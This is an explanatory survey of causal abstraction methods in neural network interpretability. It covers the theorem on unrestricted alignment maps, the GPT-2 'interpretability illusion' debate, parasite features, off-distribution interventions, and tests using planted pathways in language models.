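- Countable inputs. One could list the possible inputs one after another. This is true of text, which consists of finite strings from a fixed vocabulary, and of digital images. It is false of inputs that can be any real number.
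- No lost information. Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers (the architecture behind most language models) have this property with probability 1 when their weights are random, if one ignores rounding.
- Reachable answers. In every layer, for every possible answer, some setting of the activations makes the network prefer that answer to all others. Some language models have tokens that they can never output, but this seems to be rare.
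- Enough room. The network is deep and wide enough to give each high-level variable a unit of its own, with causes in earlier layers than their effects and at least one unit left over in each layer.
- Correct answers. The network solves the task on every input.

The hand-built equality network fails the second assumption because it turns (1,1,1,1) and (0,0,0,0) into the same hidden activations, all zeros. Suppose a rival high-level model stores a copy of the first object and does everything else in one step. Under this model, if (1,1,1,1) is the base and (0,0,0,0) is the source, swapping in the source's first object should give "no", since the first pair no longer matches. But because the two inputs have identical hidden activations, the network still answers "yes" after any swap under any alignment map, so no alignment map can make the rival model match the network.

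Trained networks rarely discard so much information that different inputs produce identical activations. Sutter and colleagues ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations.

### How the map can do the work itself

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. For a layer that holds one high-level variable, it goes roughly as follows.

1. Give the variable one coordinate of the translated activations, and leave the other coordinates unmapped.
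2. Choose the map so that each coordinate, by itself, identifies the whole activation vector. This is possible because only countably many activation vectors can occur, while a single coordinate offers uncountably many real numbers to label them with. Since the network loses no information, each coordinate also identifies the input.
3. If there is no swap, translating the activations and translating them back returns the original vector, and the network gives its usual correct answer.
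4. After a swap, the variable's coordinate identifies the source and the others identify the base. This mixture never occurs in an ordinary run, so nothing yet determines which activations it should translate back to.
5. Work out from the two labels what the high-level model predicts, pick an unused activation vector that makes the network give that answer, and let the mixture translate back to it. There is always an unused one, because slightly changing a vector that clearly favours an answer leaves the answer the same.

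Suppose a network for the equality task keeps all 16 binary inputs apart, and we label each input with its value as a binary number. The base (1,0,1,1) is 11 and the source (1,0,0,1) is 9. With two coordinates, the ordinary runs give (11, 11) and (9, 9), and replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (9, 11). If the swapped variable is B2, the three-comparison model predicts "yes", so the map sends (9, 11) to activations that produce "yes". If the variable is a copy of the first object, the prediction is "no", and a different map sends (9, 11) to activations that produce "no". Each map is a lookup table that contains the high-level model's answers. The rest of the network only has to read the answer out, so its weights need not resemble either model.

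### Learning such maps from examples

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not whether it can be learned. Sutter and colleagues tried three kinds of map. The first is the identity map, which leaves the activations unchanged, so the search can only pick out neurons. The second is a rotation, as in ordinary DAS. The third is a reversible residual network (RevNet), a neural network that can be run backwards exactly and becomes more flexible with more layers or units.

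On the hierarchical equality task, the identity map generally did worst. Rotations reproduced the pattern from the original DAS experiments, with much lower IIA in the third layer. With a ten-layer RevNet, the drop disappeared, and IIA for the models with one or two intermediate comparisons was close to perfect in every layer. The drop therefore depends on the map, which makes it weaker evidence of where the network stores its comparisons. The most flexible RevNets also reached over 80% IIA on untrained networks with random weights.

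The result for language models was more extreme. The task was indirect object identification, in which the language model reads "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The high-level model has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first person named. If so, the answer is the second name; otherwise, it is the first. Replacing this variable's value with its value from a sentence in which the first person named is the giver should therefore change "Juana" to "Kristi".

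Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia models, which have saved copies from throughout training and ranged from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task, but RevNets gave perfect IIA on the untrained versions of all four. The largest model learned the task at around training step 3,000, while an eight-layer RevNet scored close to 100% at every step, including before training. With rotations, IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and was close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

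These untrained models violate the fifth assumption because they cannot do the task. The proof uses that assumption only for runs where the swap changes nothing, since the map must then return the network's own activations. When the base and source differ, the map can supply the answer.

A further experiment used networks whose method was known. The task involves three pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the middle pair and at least one outer pair match. One high-level model, And-Or-And, checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then returns "true" if either check succeeds. The other, And-Or, checks whether the middle pair matches and whether either outer pair matches, then returns "true" if both checks succeed. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to follow And-Or-And in its second layer and another to follow And-Or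 in its second layer, then tested both models on both networks.

| Network trained to follow | Map | IIA for And-Or-And | IIA for And-Or |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | Rotation | about 1.00 | about 0.75 |
| And-Or-And | RevNet | about 1.00 | almost as high |
| And-Or | Rotation | about 0.65 | about 1.00 |
| And-Or | RevNet | about 1.00 | about 1.00 |

With rotations, the model that the network had learned to follow scored better than the other model, but with RevNets the scores did not distinguish the two models. This failure is stronger evidence against unrestricted maps than the results on untrained networks, because researchers usually study trained networks and want to know which of several methods the network uses.

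### Where flexible maps failed

On the equality task, IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map for the rival high-level model described earlier, which copies the first object and does the rest in one step. Sutter and colleagues investigated why the RevNet could not fit this model. IIA on the training data stayed below about 55% with 1.28 million training examples but exceeded 99% with only 1,000. The RevNet could memorise a small sample but probably lacked the capacity to memorise a large one.

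The network kept all inputs distinct, but the closest pairs of activation vectors in the third layer were only about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.085 for the inputs. These pairs agreed on both comparisons, so the network could treat them alike. This suggests that a map has more trouble recovering information that the network has squeezed together, a practical limit that the theorem doesn't cover. Multi-layered reversible networks (RevNets) could not learn the map for this high-level model, but they fitted the others well. Geiger, Harding and Icard's statement that such networks could not learn the maps whose existence the theorem guarantees is therefore true only of this model.

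In the main experiments on indirect object identification, Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on new sentences that reused names from the maps' training data. When they tested on new names, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the RevNet still scored perfectly and the rotation did reasonably well. So the maps for the untrained model depended on the particular names, while training the model had given it some structure that carried over to new ones.

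### An older argument about what counts as computing

Geiger, Harding and Icard connect the theorem to a debate about what makes it true that a physical object runs a program. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that simple accounts make this condition far too easy to meet. If running a program only requires some pairing between the object's states and the program's states, then a rock warming in the sun counts as running the program, because the physical states it passes through can be paired in order with the program's states.

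David Chalmers (1996) answered that a program's state has several parts. Each part needs its own counterpart in the object, and the counterparts must affect one another as the program specifies, even in situations that never arise. The rock does not meet these requirements. Causal abstraction makes similar requirements precise, using separate groups of variables and interventions. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that these requirements are still too weak if the analyst can use any map to define the parts.

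Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this conclusion for implementation. If a high-level model is an abstraction of a network under some map, one can use the map to control the network one variable at a time, exactly as the model predicts. This control is valuable to anyone who thinks a causal explanation should show what would happen if things were different, and the proof shows how to achieve it. They compare the theorem with older results on internal models, which hold that any agent that performs well enough must contain a structure corresponding to its environment. But they deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation.

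One of their examples is a circuit that solves hierarchical equality without checking the second pair by itself. One part, D1, checks whether the first pair matches. Another, D2, computes the final answer from all four inputs at once, and the output copies D2. The second pair matches exactly when D1 equals D2, so one can translate D1 and D2 into the two pair comparisons, B1 and B2, and back again without losing anything. The circuit therefore implements the three-comparison model. Setting B1 to 1 requires setting D1 to 1 and rewriting D2's rule so that it compares only the last two inputs. A linear map could not produce this translation, because whether two bits are equal is not a linear function of the bits.

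Many people would say this circuit does not really use three comparisons. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this intuition is about explanation. If we only wanted to explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs, for one network at one moment, they think we could ask for little more. But researchers usually observe a small sample of behaviour and want to know what the network will do on other inputs or after further training. The task may also be loosely defined. A child who solves the equality task with shapes and faces by making three comparisons should also solve it when arrows replace the faces, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails, she was not representing sameness in general.

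On this view, a good explanation has to predict behaviour on new inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that this is possible. The study used linear maps to locate high-level variables in language models, and found that these variables help predict the models' behaviour on unfamiliar variants of a task, including variants on which other prediction methods can fail. For instance, one variant of the price task that Wu and colleagues gave to Alpaca changes the currency to Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Roughly, the models answered correctly when they handled the new input using a computation that they already carried out. This supports the idea that abstraction can help prediction, but it does not show that linear maps predict better than flexible ones,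 because the study used only linear maps.

### Allowing only linear maps

The proof requires a map that can send each mixture of base and source to a separately chosen place. A rotation cannot do this, because it applies the same linear transformation to every activation vector. Another reason to favour linear maps is that later parts of the network can easily use any information that a weighted sum of activations can recover. Neuroscientists often make the same assumption when they fit linear maps from brain recordings to computational models.

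Researchers have used linear maps to find variables in many tasks, including arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and syntax. As Geiger, Harding and Icard point out, all of this work assumed that the variables would be linear if they existed. It shows that linear maps often work, but gives little evidence of how much they miss.

The clearest counterexample comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found what they called "onion" representations. Each symbol has its own direction, which the network scales according to the symbol's position in the sequence. If the scales for three positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the network stores "a b a" as 1.01 times the direction for "a" plus 0.1 times the direction for "b". Both copies of "a" lie on the same line, so swapping the value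 along that line changes both. No linear subspace holds the third symbol alone, although the network does store it.

Evidence from large language models is more disputed. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no one who had shown that a pretrained large language model represents a causal variable non-linearly. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) see growing evidence that networks store relevant information non-linearly. Part of the disagreement is about what "linear" means. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which is non-linear if each concept must have a single direction. But the circle lies in a flat subspace, so it fits the linear representation hypothesis if the hypothesis only requires a subspace.

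Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) show in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* that the curve itself matters. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities in the same way, then checked how well distances between activations matched distances along this second curve.

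| Concept | Correlation, measured along the activation curve | Correlation, measured in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

They also changed the activations step by step from one value to another. Along the curve, the model's answer shifted smoothly through the values in between, for example from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along a straight line, probability jumped between values that are not neighbours, and sometimes an unrelated word became more likely than any of them.

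These results are evidence against setting a variable by moving the activation in a straight line. They are weaker evidence against interchange interventions with a rotation, because swapping the whole subspace that contains the circle inserts a value from a real run, which is already on the curve. The rotation fails when two variables share a subspace, as the positions do in the onion code.

Linear maps can be too permissive as well. Sutter and colleagues found that a rotation's IIA sometimes exceeded the network's accuracy on the task, so the rotation itself may have learned part of the task. *Parasite Features* reports that linear maps can join directions that are unrelated in the network's normal computation.

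### Penalising complex maps

A milder rule would allow any map but penalise complex ones. Researchers had a similar debate about probes, because a complex probe may memorise a concept instead of revealing what the network encodes. Sutter and colleagues list several responses from that debate. Pimentel and colleagues (2020) measured the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity, and Voita and Titov (2020) used description length, which penalises solutions that take more information to specify.

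The Pythia results give this idea some support. An eight-layer RevNet fitted the largest model at every stage of training, but RevNets with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later. The complexity needed for a perfect fit therefore fell as the model learned. A plot of IIA against complexity would distinguish the trained model from the untrained one, even though both reach the same maximum score.

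Nobody has a principled way to decide how large the penalty should be, in points of IIA, for each extra layer. The measure of complexity also depends on the family of maps. For example, the onion code can be described in one sentence, but no rotation can express it, and a RevNet might need many layers to do so.

Such a penalty could also reject a computation that the network does carry out. On the task with three pairs, rotations in the last two layers fitted And-Or-And better early in training than later, while RevNets kept fitting it almost perfectly. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the network may have stored the variables first in a simple form and later in a non-linear one. If they are right, the penalty would count against And-Or-And as a description of the trained network, even though the network had changed only its encoding.

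### Borrowing control tasks from probing

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels, where only memorisation can help, and compares its score with the score on the real labels. Arora and colleagues (2024) later applied the method to causal abstraction. Running the search on an untrained network serves a similar purpose, and Wu and colleagues did this with Alpaca's architecture.

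These controls can show when a score is uninformative. If a RevNet gets 100% on an untrained Pythia model, then getting 100% on the trained model with the same test is no evidence that training produced the high-level variable. Non-linear maps that lead a benchmark should therefore also have to score higher on the trained network than on an untrained one.

A map's failure on the control is harder to interpret. On the equality task, the model that copies the first object could have served as a control. The RevNet scored about 50% on it, which would suggest that the map was not flexible enough to produce a spurious result. Yet on untrained networks, RevNets reached over 80% with another high-level model for the same task. The amount of data matters too, since the RevNet could fit 1,000 examples of the copying model but not 1.28 million. A control therefore has to match the real test in training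 set size and in the difficulty of its high-level model, and there is no general method for matching the difficulty.

### Requiring the map to work on new inputs

Testing on new inputs is the restriction closest to what Geiger, Harding and Icard want from an explanation. It also separated the trained Pythia model from the untrained one when the names changed. The new inputs have to differ from the training inputs in some systematic way, which the researcher has to choose. Ordinary held-out data is not enough. In the equality task, the test inputs were new because they were random real values, but RevNets still scored above 80% on untrained networks.

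IIA may drop on such inputs because the map overfitted or because the network uses a different method there. For example, a network might compare shapes in three steps but handle arrows by some shortcut, in which case an accurate description of its method for shapes should fail on arrows. Checking whether the network still answers correctly may not distinguish the two explanations, since a correct answer is possible under both.

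Sutter and colleagues ran the test with new names on only one high-level model. Running it on the networks they trained to follow And-Or or And-Or-And would be more informative. If the RevNet's fit to the wrong model failed on systematically different inputs while its fit to the right one held, generalisation could help choose between explanations of a trained network. If both fits held, generalisation would only help to rule out untrained networks.

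### The missing theory of encoding

None of these proposals gives a reason, independent of the scores, to choose one class of maps before the search begins. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. A researcher who has grounds to expect linear encoding can use linear maps, and others may have to trade accuracy against complexity. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to read the Pythia results as support for linear encoding, since the rotation's score followed the model's accuracy so closely, but they say they cannot formalize this intuition.

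A theory that predicts how a network will encode a given concept would provide such a reason. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) offer such a theory for a few concepts in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. How often two months appear together in text depends only on how far apart they are in the year. They proved that this symmetry leads word embedding models, which represent each word as a vector, to arrange the months in a circle. Similar reasoning explains why historical years form a smooth curve and why linear probes can recover the latitude and longitude of cities. The predictions also matched the representations in large language models.

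With such a theory, a researcher could fix the shape of the map in advance and then test whether swaps work. But the theory concerns concepts whose structure is visible in word statistics. The variables in high-level models are usually intermediate results, such as a carry in addition or the match between two objects, and no comparable theory exists for these. Geiger, Harding and Icard also suspect that the right restriction will differ between brains and artificial networks, and between sets of tasks.

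## Effects created by the intervention itself

Even a map that researchers have good reason to allow can mislead them. An interchange intervention may produce a combination of activations that never occurs when the network runs undisturbed. That combination may cause the network to give the predicted answer by a route it does not normally use, so the result would not show how the network usually works.

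### A swap along the diagonal

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen with a single direction. Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first, which they call disconnected, is 1 for one input and −1 for another, but it has no effect on anything later in the network. The second, which they call dormant, is 0 for every input, and the output equals it.

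Swapping along a direction v of length 1 means moving the base activation along v until its component in that direction equals the source's:

h_new = h_b + [v · (h_s − h_b)] v

For one rotated coordinate, distributed alignment search (DAS) replaces the base's component along a unit vector v with the source's component. Suppose the source is (1,0) and the base is (−1,0), so source minus base is (2,0). If v points along the diagonal, it is (1,1)/√2, and v · (2,0) is √2. The swap therefore adds √2 v, which is (1,1), to the base.

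| What we swap | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal direction | (0, 1) | 1 |

Patching along the diagonal adds half of the inputs' difference in the first coordinate to the second coordinate. A rotation can make the diagonal one of its axes, so DAS may select the diagonal if the high-level model predicts an output of 1.

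A slightly larger network has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x) on input x. Its output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. Replacing the third unit's value with its value from a run on x′ changes the output to x′, as it should. Swapping only the component along the diagonal of the first two units changes the second unit from 0 to (x′ − x)/2. This adds x′ − x to the output, which again becomes x′. Both swaps therefore score perfectly, although only the third unit carries the input to the output in normal runs.

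### The dispute over GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, where the high-level variable records which of the two names comes first. They ran DAS in layer 8, both inside the MLP, a block that processes each token separately, and on the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output. Earlier research had found that this MLP contributed little to the task.

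The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations cannot affect its output. These dimensions form its null space. Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the learned direction that lay in the null space and repeated the swap. Every direction in the residual stream can affect some later component, so there they removed the part that does not affect three attention heads important for the task.

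The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's average preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% means the model has no preference on average, and a larger reduction means it prefers the wrong name, which is the intended effect.

| What they swapped | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
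| Whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

They concluded that the residual stream direction was faithful to the model's computation and that the MLP direction was an "interpretability illusion".

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected that label. They first applied the null-space test to the copying network's third unit, a unit that everyone agrees is faithful. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping this unit gives 5. Removing the part of the unit's direction that does not affect the output leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this vector gives only 1.8, so 80% of the effect is lost.

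That loss comes from the length of the vector. The formula uses v twice, so a vector shorter than 1 moves the activation too little. Wu and colleagues report that the original code rescales v to length 1. In this network, rescaling removes the loss and the swap gives 5 again, although they say it would increase the loss. Their conclusion still holds, because the test cannot distinguish the faithful unit from the suspect diagonal with or without rescaling. Both give 5 with rescaling, and without it the diagonal gives 2.6, which is better than the faithful unit's 1.8.

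The geometric argument that some overlap with the null space is normal also holds, because nothing makes real inputs produce activations that avoid the directions later layers ignore. Overlap alone therefore proves nothing. But this argument does not explain the MLP result. Swapping the whole MLP vector did not have the intended effect, so the learned direction worked only by separating parts of the activation that normally change together.

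Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP swap changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% in the residual stream, and they regard the MLP result as a failure to find anything. The preference measure can exaggerate an effect, since a fall in the right name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% counts as a reduction of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues reply that a component matters if it reliably removes half of the preference, because three such components together would change the answer. But a researcher who relied on IIA would not have accepted the MLP direction, so this experiment is weak evidence that DAS misleads people in practice.

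In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts, for example to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained and tested on one pair can overfit, and that it supports only the trivial high-level model "return the source's answer". This objection is sound for the facts experiment but does not apply to the names experiment, which was tested on new names and sentence templates.

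Researchers still disagree about which directions count as the network's own variables. In the two-coordinate example, we could take the two diagonals as the axes. Each diagonal then carries information about the input and affects the output, but their effects cancel, so the swap changes one of two real variables. Makelov and colleagues accept that their copying network gives no reason to prefer either description. For GPT-2, they think cancelling variables are less likely, partly because they found directions with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. That is their best argument, since training cannot have put a variable for name order into random weights. "Illusion" is therefore a fair word if the claim is that the MLP normally passes on the order of the names, though the swap does support the weaker claim that the direction can influence the output.

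### Parasite features

The diagonal example needs a coordinate with no effect on the output. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues show that an intervention can also create an effect from two directions with ordinary but unrelated functions. They describe a variable as having an input side, which determines its value for each input, and an output side, which determines how that value affects the answer. A parasite feature combines the input side of one direction with the output side of the other.

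A parasite feature involves a discriminative direction D on the input side and a steering direction S on the output side. For some threshold d, the activation's component along D is above d for every input in one class and below −d for every input in the other. The network gives one answer when the component along S is above a threshold t, and the other answer when it is below −t. An alignment map has found a parasite feature if it uses differences along D to move activations along S, although the two directions are causally independent in the network.

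Sutter and colleagues do not formally define "causally independent". They suggest that either of two signs is sufficient: the concepts are unrelated in the training data, or moving along D does not shift the boundary between answers along S.

### How a linear map joins the two directions

With an invertible linear map, a swap of one coordinate has the form

h_new = h_b + [r · (h_s − h_b)] w.

The map measures the difference between the inputs along r and adds it along w. The two vectors must be the same in a rotation but can differ in a general linear map. If D and S are at right angles, such a map can take r = D and w = D + λS. It then also adds the difference measured along D to the S direction, amplified by a factor of λ.

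Sutter and colleagues proved that a suitable map exists if D and S are different lines and

gap / spread > (max + t) / 2d.

Here "gap" is the smallest distance between a normal activation and a steering threshold, "spread" is the largest difference along D within a class, and "max" is the largest absolute component along S. When D and S are at right angles, λ must lie between the two sides of the inequality, large enough that a swap between classes changes the answer and small enough that a swap within a class does not. The proof also requires the network to agree with the high-level model without intervention, which the stated conditions do not guarantee.

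Suppose sentences about men lie between −1.1 and −0.9 along D, and sentences about women lie between 0.9 and 1.1. The verb is "is" when the component along S is below −1 and "are" when it is above 1, and all the sentences are at −2 along S. With d = 0.8, the condition is 5 > 1.875, so λ = 2 is allowed. If the base sentence is about a man, at −1, and the source sentence is about a woman, at 1, their difference of 2 along D becomes a move of 4 along S, from −2 to 2, and the verb changes to "are". A swap between two sentences about men moves the activation by at most 0.4 along S, so the verb stays the same.

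A rotation can transfer at most half of a difference to a perpendicular direction, so here it would only move the value from −2 to about −1. However, a second theorem shows that rotations can still find parasite features if the classes are far enough apart (d > max + t) and vary little internally.

### From gender to verb number, and from carries to any number

Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia 1B with sentence openings such as "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter". In their high-level model, the verb's number depends on the subject's gender, so "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". English has no such rule, so a competent language model should not follow it.

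They used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the whole vector, applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates, and swaps the first coordinate. After they trained it on 400 pairs, the subject's gender controlled the verb's number on new pairs. In Qwen2 1.5B, the best layer made the intended verb form about 17 times more likely relative to the other form, compared with about 8 times for a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map made it about 12 times more likely, so the rotations may have found parasite features in that model too.

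To see what the map captured, they moved activations to points across the two-dimensional plane and recorded the effect. Gender varied along one diagonal and the verb's number changed along the other. The normal activations all lay in a region where the verb did not change. By contrast, for real subject-verb agreement, activations from singular and plural subjects lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs.

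Using the same woman as both base and source exposes this particular artifact. The swap then changes nothing, so the network outputs "is", while the high-level model predicts "are", and no map can remove this mismatch. Sutter and colleagues trained swaps within a gender to leave the verb unchanged, so the result concerns swaps between genders and does not show perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

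Their second case is harder to dismiss, because Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. Rotations had failed to find the carry there, but with the more flexible map at layer 20, swapping the carry changed the answer by 10, as it should. The researchers then trained maps to make the same difference in carry change the answer by each number from 1 to 9. Each map worked at least 96.6% of the time, although no sensible method of addition uses a carry to change the answer by 3. Removing the two-dimensional plane reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%.

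Success with 10 is therefore poor evidence that the model uses this plane to carry, though the model may still have a carry variable elsewhere. More flexible maps have more ways to combine unrelated directions, so their higher benchmark scores may come partly from parasite features. The theorem about unrestricted maps covers the extreme case.

### Activations outside their natural range

Another approach is to look for activations that the network does not normally produce. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) compared activations after an intervention with natural ones using the Earth Mover's Distance, the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. Their baseline was the distance between sets of natural activations. Boundless DAS, adding the average difference between two classes, and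 reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder all produced distances above this baseline.

It is hard to swap coordinates between natural activations without producing unnatural ones. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the circle. Grant and colleagues proved that enough coordinate swaps will produce a point outside any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes.

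Divergence is harmless to a claim about the network's later computation if it doesn't affect that computation. It can also be harmless when only the sign of a variable matters, even if the variable's exact size never occurs with those values of the other variables. Whether divergence is harmless depends on the claim, because a change that cancels out by the final layer could still invalidate a claim about an earlier layer.

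In their example of harmful divergence, a network has four inputs (a, b, c, d) and assigns class A if the sum of three units is positive, and class B otherwise:

```
u1 = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
u2 = ReLU(b − 0.5)
u3 = ReLU(a + b − c − d)
```

The intervention adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to activations from class B.

| Activation | u1, u2, u3 | Class |
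|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) from B, changed to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) from B, changed to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |

Both changes give class A, but the first works only through u3, which is 0 for every natural activation. Grant and colleagues suggest moving such an activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations. Here that mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are 0 and the effect disappears.

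This remedy can also reject good interventions. The second changed activation moves to the same point and also loses its effect, although its units had exactly matched those of a natural A activation. A mixture of two natural activations is not always natural, and here the network does not assign the mixture to class A.

Grant and colleagues also tried to prevent divergence during the search. Their counterfactual latent loss penalises the distance between the activation after a swap and the average natural activation for the variable values the swap should produce. In a reproduction of the Boundless DAS experiment on the price task, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering IIA. On an artificial task with ten classes, a version of the loss applied only to the causal directions cut the Earth Mover's Distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with IIA above 99% in both cases. Alignments trained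 this way also transferred better to classes outside the training set. But the target is still an average, so it can have the same fault as (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). They caution that less divergence does not guarantee that there are no hidden routes.

### Testing the safeguards on planted routes

Nobody knows which successful swaps in an ordinary language model are genuine, so it is hard to tell whether a safeguard works. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) addresses this by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. A pathway switches on only if an activation goes further in some direction than on any test prompt, so the models' normal answers stay the same. Switching the pathways off after a successful intervention shows whether the success depended on them.

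Each score below is the probability that a detector ranks a wrong-route success as more suspicious than a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. "Out of range" pathways can push individual neurons beyond their usual values. "In range" pathways keep every neuron within its usual values, so only the combination of values is unusual.

| Model and task | Pathway | Distance to nearest natural activation | Clamping | Clamping after projection |
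|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B, pronoun gender | Out of range | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Pythia 6.9B, pronoun gender | In range | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 6.9B, verb agreement | Out of range | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Pythia 6.9B, verb agreement | In range | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, pronoun gender | Out of range | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, pronoun gender | In range | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
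| Qwen2.5 7B, verb agreement | Out of range | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, verb agreement | In range | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Distance from natural activations was often worse than chance at detecting wrong-route successes, because these were closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can change the answer through a hidden pathway, while the genuine route often needs a larger one. Reversing the ranking would not give a reliable detector, because the scores for verb agreement in Pythia are above 0.5. Measuring divergence at the site of the swap is therefore a poor way to tell whether a success is genuine.

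Clamping reruns the later layers while holding each neuron within the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears. This works well for pathways that push neurons outside that range, but poorly for pathways that stay within it. Projecting the later activations onto nearby natural ones before clamping helps in some cases, but not for pronoun gender in Qwen. Clamping would probably also miss the parasite that links gender to verb number. That swap moves the activation along a direction the model uses for number, so the later activity may resemble that of a normal sentence with a plural verb.

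The search itself makes the problem worse. With planted out-of-range pathways present, 81–100% of DAS's successes on pronoun gender relied mainly on them. For verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen. Penalizing unusual activity in later layers reduced the share on pronoun gender in GPT-2 from nearly 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that carry the real variable, at least 92% of the remaining successes still used the planted pathways, even with the penalty. The penalty therefore helps when the real variable is available to the search, but researchers are usually still trying to find out whether it is.

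In the same models without planted pathways, clamping flagged at most 0.8% of the successes of standard interventions. This is good evidence against out-of-range pathways on these tasks, because clamping caught 80–94% of the planted out-of-range pathways at the same threshold. It caught at most 2.6% of the planted in-range pathways, so in-range pathways could be common but undetected. The main exception to the low flag rate was Qwen, where clamping flagged about 30% of successes on verb agreement when DAS could not use its usual direction.

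Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because information cannot bypass a swap there as it can bypass an MLP. This prevents the problem in their example but does not rule out parasite features, which Sutter and colleagues found in the residual stream. The null-space test also misses parasites, because the network may actually use the discriminative direction elsewhere.

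Removing the supposed variable and checking whether the network still works is more informative, but the result depends on how much one removes. In the two-coordinate example, deleting the diagonal component of (−1,0) leaves (−0.5, 0.5) and changes the output from 0 to 0.5, which makes a spurious direction look necessary. Deleting both coordinates leaves the output at 0. Sutter and colleagues avoided this error in their addition experiment by removing the whole plane. Even so, later layers can sometimes compensate for what was removed.

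The attempt to make the carry change the answer by 3 or 7 works like a control task, with the advantage that it doesn't depend on unusual activations. But a map that fails to produce these arbitrary effects could still have combined two unrelated directions to produce the one effect the researcher wanted.

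## Scoring a model that fits only partly

Suppose that every successful swap is genuine, but that swaps succeed only 80% of the time. Most results on trained networks are similarly partial. A perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) does not establish that the high-level model exactly abstracts the network, and the meaning of a lower score depends on how the researcher chose the swaps. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives a common but stronger reading, in which an IIA of 100% means exact abstraction and a lower IIA measures how close the model comes to it.

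### What goes into the average

An IIA of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing what a swap with no effect would score. Suppose a yes-or-no task has a variable with two equally common values, and changing the variable always changes the answer. In half of all pairs, the base and source share a value, so the high-level model predicts no change. If the network gets all of those pairs right, an IIA of 80% means that only 60% of the remaining swaps worked. Where every swap should change the answer, as in the search for the carry, 80% is a much better score because it means that 80% of the swaps worked.

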